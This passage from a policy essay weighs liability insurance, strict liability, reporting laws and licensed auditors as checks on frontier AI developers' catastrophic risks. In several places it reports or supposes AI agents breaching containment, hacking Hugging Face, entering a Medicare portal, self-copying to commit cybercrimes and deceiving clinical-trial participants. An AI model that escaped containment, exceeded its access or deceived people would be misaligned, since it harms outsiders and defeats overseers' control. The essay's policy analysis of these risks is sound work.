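Weil concedes that extreme, very low-probability catastrophes are "unlikely to affect the premium". Because an insurer can lose no more than it has, he thinks it has no more at stake in these risks than a paid auditor does.

Suppose a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that has sold the developer a $2 billion policy expects to pay only 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million a year. If the developer halves the risk, society gains $500 million a year on average, but the premium falls by only about $1 million. The insurer also has little reason to investigate. Spending $3 million to find out whether the chance was 0.1% or 0.05% would waste money, unless the work also helped it estimate smaller claims.

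It might well do so, which is the main reason Weil thinks insurance would help with catastrophes anyway. Tighter security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents reduce both ordinary claims and extreme risks. He cites OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, as the kind of failure that could also lead to something far worse.

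This is plausible for those precautions. But an insurer would look for the cheapest way to avoid claims, and Weil himself acknowledged in 2024 that this might do less to reduce the extreme risks. For example, a developer could reduce its claims by turning away risky customers while still running its most capable models internally with poor containment.

His other answer is to make developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose a jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm was $2 billion, so the court would award each of the 100 another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. The developer would then pay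 for the catastrophic risk while the developer still exists and the courts still function.

Current law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the harm. California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages at all, so developers there would have to pay them themselves, and premiums wouldn't reflect the risk. The proposal could also discourage disclosure. In Weil's example, the developer has about 200 times as much to lose if its near miss comes to light, and a developer that was slow to report a breach under the old rules is unlikely to be quicker under the new ones.

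Weil would keep targeted public oversight for the most extreme risks, rather than rely on insurance alone, and would require insurers to disclose their assessments. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes, so Trout (2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*) first proposes special liability rules, modelled on those for nuclear power. They would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

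Liability for these events would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer would keep only a few defences, such as showing that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive, so only the developer would pay, and not, for example, the business that deployed the model. Insurers could then concentrate their money on covering one company instead of several for the same accident. A cap would limit liability, so insurers could calculate the most they might owe.

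Trout argues that a legal cap on AI developers' liability would favor them less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. If the law set the cap well above what a developer could afford and required the developer to buy insurance, he argues, victims would receive more money than under unlimited liability. He doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects it would only reduce AI development.

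Weil rejected this kind of bargain the same year, in a reply to other authors. He argued that limiting liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe by regulation, he argued, so developers should bear the extreme risks. Trout's answer holds only while the cap stays above what developers can pay, and their finances have changed very fast. Reuters, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at that valuation. The company's value would fall sharply after a catastrophe, and it could not pay out anything like $1.4 trillion, but it might be able to pay more than $200 billion, in which case the cap would protect its shareholders.

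Trout gives several reasons for requiring developers to carry insurance on top of liability. One is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. In AI, the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimated the danger and so moved fastest. A premium makes that developer pay now for a risk it underestimates. Compulsion also prevents adverse selection, because safe developers have to buy policies too.

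### When insurance outweighs moral hazard

By the time of his 2025 article, Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. The article is more cautious than its predecessor. In it, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, and answers in two steps.

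The first step is to ask whether uninsured companies take too little care, and why. If they already take enough, insurance can only make things worse, because it weakens an incentive that was about right. The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct the causes well enough to offset the moral hazard.

Trout thinks insurers have little to correct when the likely victims are customers. A chatbot that invents facts drives away business, so its developer already wants to fix it. Insurers have more to correct when the victims are strangers and the accident is rare and very large. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they hacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test.

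He thinks frontier developers neglect accidents like this for several reasons. They are racing for a market their leaders describe in existential terms, and work on very unlikely disasters gives them no reliable advantage. Much safety research is expensive to begin and easy for rivals to copy. A disaster at one company would hurt the reputation of them all, so each can save money on precautions while the others share the damage. And young companies with optimistic founders tend to ignore risks they have never seen materialise. As evidence, he cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority, though we can't tell from the survey how much safety research would be enough.

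### Whether large developers are judgment-proof

The most familiar argument for compulsory insurance is that developers are judgment-proof. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion and notes that no single company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Lawfare makes the same point with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage.

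Trout asked whether a developer could pay $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover, rather than whether it could pay for the worst imaginable disaster. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, so he thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt any of them. He thought it could well bankrupt smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

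His figures come from mid-2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Revenue isn't profit, but either company could probably survive a $20 billion judgment more easily now than in mid-2025.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Judgment-proofness is a serious problem for the largest disasters, and nobody thinks a developer could pay for another pandemic. But $20 billion of insurance would cover only about 0.1% of that loss, or 16% of another Katrina. Trout argues that insurance can't do much to solve the problem for the largest developers, so the case for a mandate has to rest mostly on the race, the neglected research and the overconfidence.

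Trout supports this with his intuition that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If Trout is right, they would probably not change course to save on premiums either. He regards a premium above 10% of the policy limit as exorbitant. A 10% premium on a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic.

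Trout accepts that premiums alone would not slow the race. If an insurer only charged each developer its expected losses, he writes, the developers would face the same trade-offs as before. He relies instead on insurers' ability to refuse to sell a policy, demand specified precautions, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Weil relies much more on the price. For honest disclosure, the power to refuse coverage probably matters more than the price, since a developer can afford a surcharge but, under a mandate, can't operate without a policy.

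### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout says that whether insurers would use these powers depends on what coverage the law requires developers to buy and from whom. He compares a mandate he thinks would achieve very little with one he thinks would work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
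| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for critical infrastructure failure; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Captives | Allowed | Pure captives barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best, which grades insurers |
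| Likely sellers | Several competing insurers | One mutual or one pool of insurers |

Insurers would mostly treat the broad version like other new markets, even though it sounds more ambitious. They would offer small policies, exclude catastrophes and wait to learn about the other risks from claims. Competing for customers and data, they would be tempted to undercharge. They would cover thousands of businesses and could not afford to examine each one closely. The largest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

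Weil's 2024 proposal had a similar weakness because it let a developer self-insure if its investors supplied enough capital, which Trout also opposes. Requiring developers to hold a certain amount of money does not bring in an outsider to question them.

Under the narrow version, an insurer could lose $2 billion on its first claim, so it could not wait for claims data. It would have to model how a catastrophe might happen and examine the developers before insuring them. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention from insurers. With only a few customers, the insurer could also afford to employ specialists who worked only on these risks.

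Strict liability also gives an insurer more reason to prevent accidents, because the developer must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. If victims must prove carelessness, the insurer can instead reduce its payouts by helping its customer avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging information out of court, and this may be cheaper than preventing accidents. An insurer that covers the whole industry might even resist safety research, because new precautions would raise the standard that courts expect all its customers to meet.

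Trout says that insurers have more trouble reducing losses that involve criminals, and one of the listed catastrophes, a biological attack, would probably involve a criminal. Although the insurer could not inspect the attackers, it could still press the developer to make its model less useful to them.

### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering policies above about $500 million of cover. A law requiring $2 billion would then halt frontier development, which he doesn't want. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they didn't. In such an association, insurers jointly cover a risk that the normal market won't take. Regulators have to approve it and can force insurers to join.

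Trout prefers the mutual because its owners are also its customers. It would return any surplus to them, so they would benefit from every accident they prevented. It could borrow engineers from its members, who employ most of the people who understand the technology. Members could also fund safety research through it without worrying that rivals would copy the results, because the rivals would be members too. In the pool, premiums would go to outside insurers. Trout expects the pool to charge more and invest less in prevention, though he still calls it an excellent second best.

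A mutual would also give developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose five equal members share all losses and buy no reinsurance. If one member's agents cause a $2 billion loss, that member bears $400 million and the other four bear $1.6 billion. The four would therefore want to know, before any loss occurred, whether the first was skipping containment tests. They would also be much better than an ordinary underwriter at recognising an evasive answer. Trout adds that voting on the mutual's board would be the closest practical equivalent to letting rival developers vote on each other's conduct.

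But the careless member's own share has fallen from $2 billion to $400 million, which is moral hazard. A mutual of five developers also looks rather like a captive insurer with five parents. Its members would want to catch each other's mistakes, but might all prefer that the public didn't hear of them. A developer might also be reluctant to describe an unreleased model to an organisation that its competitors own and partly staff. The joint underwriting association would know less about AI, but it would be more independent. Its independence seems a stronger argument for it than Trout allows, at least if the aim is to find out what developers aren't reporting.

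Trout and Weil also disagree about competition. Weil expects competing insurers to find the right price, because the ones that charge too much lose customers. Trout thinks they would undercharge and underinvest in safety, and wants a single insurer. The unravelling example supports Trout's view, since only an insurer without rivals could safely charge every untested developer the worst-case price. A single insurer could also overcharge. In 2024 Trout suggested that governments could regulate its premiums or that a mutual could solve the problem.

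### Strict liability without an insurance requirement

Legislators could adopt the liability half of these proposals on its own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarises a model bill for US states in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

The bill would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any 12 months. It would cover general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If it released a model's weights, it would be liable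 for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by anyone's version of that model. Businesses that deploy the models would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay.

The institute's summary of the bill lists no insurance requirement. The bill's findings, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), describe harm on a scale that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could "absorb or insure". That is a good reason to make developers liable, but it leaves open how a developer would pay. Under the bill, a developer would have some reason to insure against a $1 billion accident that it could survive, but no financial reason to insure against losses greater than those that would bankrupt it. For those greater losses, nobody with money at stake would be checking its safety claims.

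The bill would still make compulsory insurance more useful if a legislature added it, because insurers would know that a catastrophe would lead to a claim. The bill would do little about smaller incidents. Based on what OpenAI has said, the Medicare breach would fall far below the thresholds. An accident that killed 99 people and met none of the other tests would also remain under existing law.

Weil sees a chance to require insurance through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. He says connecting the audits to insurance would require "only an amendment". The amendment would have to specify how much insurance developers must buy, which harms it must cover, and whether they could buy it from a company they own.

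## The case against relying on insurers

The main critics of relying on insurers are Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers would set AI premiums by crude measures such as a company's size, and that developers would then learn that spending on safety doesn't make their insurance cheaper. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and which the US government once expected to make companies more secure.

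Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, another insurance scholar, had already made a general case against relying on insurers. Trout reports that they call the claim that insurers can do part of a regulator's job the "regulation thesis". Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers can try to do this, including risk-based pricing, loss prevention services and research. But several of the usual tools only limit a problem that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for example, gives a developer a reason to avoid accidents, but an uninsured developer would have to pay for the whole accident. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore regard a deductible as a gap in the insurance rather than a way of making customers careful. Trout thinks this underestimates deductibles, since even a small one can change behaviour a good deal.

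### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance began with a reporting law. In 2002 thieves stole data on thousands of California state employees from a state data centre. California then became the first state to require companies to tell people when their personal data was breached. People who received these notices sued, and insurers started selling policies to cover the legal costs. Breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, slightly more than on detecting and investigating the breach, according to a 2015 Ponemon Institute study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff.

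In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. The government hoped insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and give discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a single regulation might take the government much longer. Weil hopes for much the same from AI insurers. The cyber market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers never identified a set of best practices or rewarded companies for following them.

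Secrecy left insurers with little data on attacks other than data breaches, and what they did gather went out of date as attackers changed tactics. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. The problem could be worse with AI, because the harms that become public are mostly the ones nobody could hide. An insurer working from public reports would hear about a chatbot that quoted a customer the wrong price, but might never hear about an agent that escaped its test environment and did no visible damage.

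Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls the complaint about missing data "distracting and misleading". He says that every new risk lacks loss data, and that an insurer can at least stress-test an AI system cheaply, which it can't do with a nuclear power plant. That is a fair reply about what a model can do, but it doesn't help much with a developer's history. An insurer can learn how often a developer's agents have escaped, and how long its staff took to notice, only from the developer's records.

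Insurers also had trouble finding out how well each customer protected itself. A company could truthfully write on a questionnaire that it encrypted its data, even if the encryption was poor. It could say that it used multi-factor authentication, the safeguard at issue between Travelers and ICS, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. A 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, cited in the notes to Trout's earlier article, is less encouraging. It concluded that technology and data were changing how insurers advertised and priced policies, but had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour. Scanning may well have improved since then, but an insurer that scanned OpenAI's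 public websites would not have found the agent that got into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running it internally.

Because insurers could not tell careful customers from careless ones, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent $2 million on better security paid the same premium as before, and much of the benefit went to its insurer.

Trout again replies that even crude premiums would limit how much developers deploy. Suppose an insurer charges 0.2% of revenue. A developer that doubles its sales from $10 billion to $20 billion then pays $40 million instead of $20 million, however careful it is. But another $20 million in premiums is unlikely to stop a developer from earning another $10 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to some of the most worrying activity. A developer earns nothing from a model in training, and a premium based on sales would not rise if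 the developer set thousands of agents to work internally. Computing power, one of the measures Weil suggests, would be a better basis, but the premium would still be the same for a careful training run and a careless one.

Cyber insurers could have inspected their customers more thoroughly, but brokers and clients pressed them to keep the process light, and a customer who disliked the questions could go to a competitor. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz identify another problem with competition. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can profit from the work by offering that customer a lower premium. An insurer that gives serious safety advice may also be sued if the advice turns out badly, which is another reason not to look too closely.

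The objection about competition counts heavily against Weil's proposal but much less against Trout's single insurer, because frontier developers could not switch to another insurer. Trout notes that even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

A thorough insurer also has to know which safeguards to ask for. Cyber insurers commonly required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but often lacked good evidence about which of these worked best. Their claims files didn't always show which safeguards a company had when it was attacked.

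Trout answers that an insurer doesn't need precise prices to insist on a safeguard, because it can refuse to cover a company without one. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout says they have since agreed on endpoint detection too, which is software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. These requirements are probably the best evidence that cyber insurers improved security at all. But such a requirement works only when someone already knows of a safeguard that helps and an inspector can check that the customer has it.

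Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on frontier AI safety beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not run a containment test, but it might not know whether the test would catch a dangerous model. It could end up requiring a test that does nothing to reduce the risk.

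### Profitable insurers and safer customers

Trout also points out that cyber insurers make money. He says they usually aim for a loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) of 40% to 60%. In 2017 two huge attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%. Among the insurers that sell the largest and most complex policies, even the worst-hit rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

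Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to their earlier levels. Trout treats the jump as an unforeseen effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020. If they are right, the surge began before the pandemic could have caused it.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, but they doubt that it makes customers safer. Loss ratios don't measure customers' safety. Suppose insurers collect $100 million in premiums and pay $45 million in claims. The next year they expect twice as many attacks, so they collect $200 million and pay $90 million. The loss ratio is 45% in both years, although the harm has doubled. Trout himself says that good aggregate pricing is little evidence that each customer pays the right price.

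An insurer can also keep its loss ratio down by declining to cover the worst losses, and Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers' profits depend partly on exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Insurers are taking a similar approach to AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A mandate could forbid such exclusions for frontier developers, as Trout proposes, but the figure suggests that few insurers would cover a catastrophe voluntarily.

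A better test of cyber insurance would compare the number of break-ins at insured companies and similar uninsured ones. Such a study would be hard to do well, because companies that buy insurance may already be more careful or have more worth stealing, and many break-ins never come to light. The sceptics rely largely on history and interviews, which can't measure the effect of insurance either. But their evidence does show that insurers often failed to do the things that were supposed to improve security, which is a good reason to doubt that insurance improved it.

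### When secrecy is cheaper than safety

Because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, its expected cost is roughly

chance of an accident × chance that the victims can prove their case × damages

Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and the victims would have a 60% chance of proving negligence. Leaving aside the deductible, the insurer expects to pay 0.04 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $2.4 million a year. It would save $1.2 million a year if better containment halved the chance of an accident, and the same amount if legal work halved the victims' chance of proving negligence. But only the containment would reduce the expected harm, from $4 million a year to $2 million.

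Now suppose the containment costs $1 million a year and the legal work costs $200,000. Either is worth paying for on its own. But once the insurer has paid for the legal work, its expected cost from accidents is only $1.2 million. Halving the chance of an accident would then save it only $600,000, so paying for secrecy has made containment a bad investment.

Trout agrees that this is the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail, and it has happened in cyber insurance. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. In the United States, a lawyer usually coordinates a company's response to a cyberattack, largely because attorney-client privilege can cover what technical investigators tell a lawyer who hired them to help give legal advice. People who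 later sue the company then can't obtain those communications. Documents that investigators produce because they expect a lawsuit have a similar protection. Insurers brought lawyers in early because lawsuits were among the largest costs of a data breach. The practice later spread to ransomware attacks, although those led to fewer lawsuits. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

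Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences, and limited which employees could see the findings. Some insisted on hiring investigators who barely knew the company's network. Increasingly, lawyers told investigators not to write a final report. They also routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, because sharing a document could forfeit its legal protection. Interviews can't show how much less secure companies became as a result, but it is hard to see how a company learns from a break-in if its investigators aren't allowed to write down what went wrong.

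The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an insured developer's agent breaks into a hospital's server after the developer's engineers ignored two warnings. The insurer would have wanted to hear about the warnings before it sold the policy. Once the hospital sues, the insurer would rather nobody put them in a report, because it has to pay if the hospital wins. The developer may have been honest with its insurer, but the public still doesn't find out.

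Insurers also deprive themselves of information this way. Each saves money on the current claim, but none builds good records of which safeguards failed. If an insurer later suspects that the developer lied in its application, the lie will be harder to prove without the report.

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, are more suspicious of insurers. They point out that when insurers pay ransoms, hackers can afford more attacks, which increases the demand for insurance, and they worry that insurers might even take steps that increase the risk. Other scholars dispute that insurers raise risks deliberately. Even if they don't, the problem of secrecy arises as long as insurers handle each claim as cheaply as they can.

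Trout's remedy is to combine strict liability with transparency laws. Strict liability would remove most of the insurer's reason to hide the engineers' mistakes. But Trout's claim that a no-fault rule would "eliminate legal ambiguity altogether" seems too strong, because the hospital would still have to show that the developer's model caused the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff note that when a criminal uses AI to find a flaw in some software and write an attack, the victim may never know that AI was involved. Under strict liability, a developer and its insurer would still gain by hiding the model's involvement. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it affects the cost of insurance.

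### Reporting by law

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory reporting, which would apply whether or not anybody sues. They also want regulators to experiment with compulsory audits and tests. They cite California's S.B. 53 as an example of the right approach. Trout supports it too, and notes that it also protects whistleblowers.

Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators know no better than insurers which safeguards to require, but they argue that government can at least make companies hand over data. Government was slow to do this in cybersecurity. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting and twenty years after California's breach law, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expected the reporting to start in 2026, and they think it could have started two decades earlier if officials had not left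 the job to insurers. That is hard to prove, since Congress can be slow for other reasons. But a legislature that had just passed an insurance mandate might well feel that it had dealt with AI risk, and Trout accepts that private regulation could crowd out public regulation.

Reporting laws also have weaknesses. A developer can report only what it knows, and OpenAI apparently missed the Medicare breach at first. Penalties can also be too small. The developer in the earlier example saves $18 million in premiums by denying its agents' escapes, so S.B. 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to catch it.

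The contents of the report matter as much as the duty to file one. Trout cites breach notification laws as a success because they made incidents harder to hide, which encouraged insurers to focus on reducing harm. But Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers were keeping investigators' findings out of writing two decades after California passed the first of those laws. State laws required companies to disclose only limited information about a breach, so a company could send the required notices without explaining what happened. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of an investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it, and in exchange requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

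If a law required only notice, an AI developer might report only that an agent had reached an outside server. A more useful law would require logs of the agent's actions, a list of the safeguards that were switched off, and the date staff first noticed. It would also set a deadline and name the office that receives the report, so that a developer could not wait four weeks and then send it to an address for public tip-offs.

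Schwarcz and Wolff expect better reporting to strengthen insurance as well. An insurer could compare a developer's application with what the developer had told the government. A developer that had reported escapes to a regulator could hardly deny them to an underwriter, but it could still leave escapes out of both the report and the application.

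## The case for licensed auditors

An outsider who could read a developer's records might find an escape that the developer had left out of both its report to the government and its insurance application. Supporters of licensed auditors want developers to hire them to do this work. Because the auditors wouldn't pay for a developer's accidents, something other than the fear of losses would have to keep them honest.

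### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government license several private regulators and require every developer to hire one. A developer could choose its regulator and later switch. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency and to develop new ways of checking developers, some of them using AI.

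*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write their own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. In exchange, a certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm done by a customer who misused its model. A developer with something to hide could stay out, but it would remain exposed to those lawsuits. When the paper was published, Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned his idea into model legislation.

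Ball wants this protection because he thinks AI developers resemble phone companies. If someone uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Intelligence plays a part in nearly everything people do, so a court might call almost any misuse of AI foreseeable. He also doesn't want judges and juries with no expertise in AI to write its first safety standards. And he notes that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford or even get insurance. If that happened to AI developers under an insurance mandate, frontier development could halt.

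The protection wouldn't apply to harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes during internal use and injures outsiders. OpenAI could therefore still be sued over the Hugging Face hack and the Medicare breach. A developer would also lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. This gives it a reason to be truthful with its auditor, much as the threat of rescission gives it a reason to be truthful with its insurer. Ball's rule is better for victims, though, because they can sue a developer that loses its protection. When an insurer rescinds a policy, they may lose the only party able to pay them.

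Ball thinks private auditors could be expert and quick. They could recruit from the AI industry, under rules that require staff to sell their shares in developers and cap the number of industry hires. They could also change a standard without waiting for a government agency to write a new rule. Legal rules can become outdated as AI changes. Many older thresholds, for example, would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

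None of this requires the auditors to bear losses. They would get their knowledge from their staff and their access to the developer, as an insurer would. Ball relies mostly on the threat of losing a licence to keep the auditors honest.

Few expert auditors exist yet. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill to regulate auditors, so they had a reason to sound discouraging. Insurers would face the same shortage, since they would hire from the same small group of specialists.

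### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two kinds of audit. The first would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety plans.

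The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain a licensed auditor to judge whether their plans were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like an insurer, the auditor would have to estimate the chance of a disaster, but the auditor would also have to weigh it against the model's benefits, which an insurer can ignore.

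Licensed auditors would have strong investigative powers. The developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including models it uses only internally. They would report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

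The annual auditors would have less freedom. A developer could restrict their note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, or make them read documents on its premises. These limits could easily leave records as thin as those from cyberattack investigations in which lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report.

The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. If the Medicare breach had counted as a loss of control over a model, OpenAI's 29 days of silence would have put it 26 days past the deadline, with a penalty of up to $26 million. That is more than the $18 million in premiums that the developer in the earlier example saved by lying. But the report would have gone to the US Department of Commerce, and the rule wouldn't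 have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

As of mid-September the bill was still in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible.

### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The California committee's analysis, written before the governor signed the bill, describes reports that list any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Developers must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The FRONTIER Act would override SB 315 and other state laws on frontier safety.

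Connecticut has gone further than other states towards licensing auditors. Weil describes a pilot, enacted this spring, that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five auditors. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

Governor Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September, as the press reported that month. Weil wrote on 29 July that the bill had failed, but LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists successful committee votes on 1 July and 13 August, so the bill was still moving when Weil wrote.

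Weil was nevertheless right that the liability shield he criticised had failed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill gave developers immunity in spring 2025 from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI. A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would instead have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither provision. It leaves audits voluntary and makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. California has until the start of 2028 to set its criteria for choosing auditors.

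Newsom signed a companion law the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the law creates a state register of AI auditors and, from 2029, lets only registered auditors audit compliance with state AI law. Auditors can't seek a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final law doesn't.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord calls for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

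### Whether developers would choose lenient auditors

Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. He compares this to how companies and banks that sold bonds chose the agencies that rated them. An agency that graded strictly could lose business to a more generous competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed in value, even though the US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised the main agencies since 1975.

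UL looks like a counterexample, because manufacturers now pay it to test their products. Weil answers that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want the UL mark to be reliable. A frontier model, however, may harm a company that has never used it. He thinks a better comparison is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it and lose money when its ratings are wrong.

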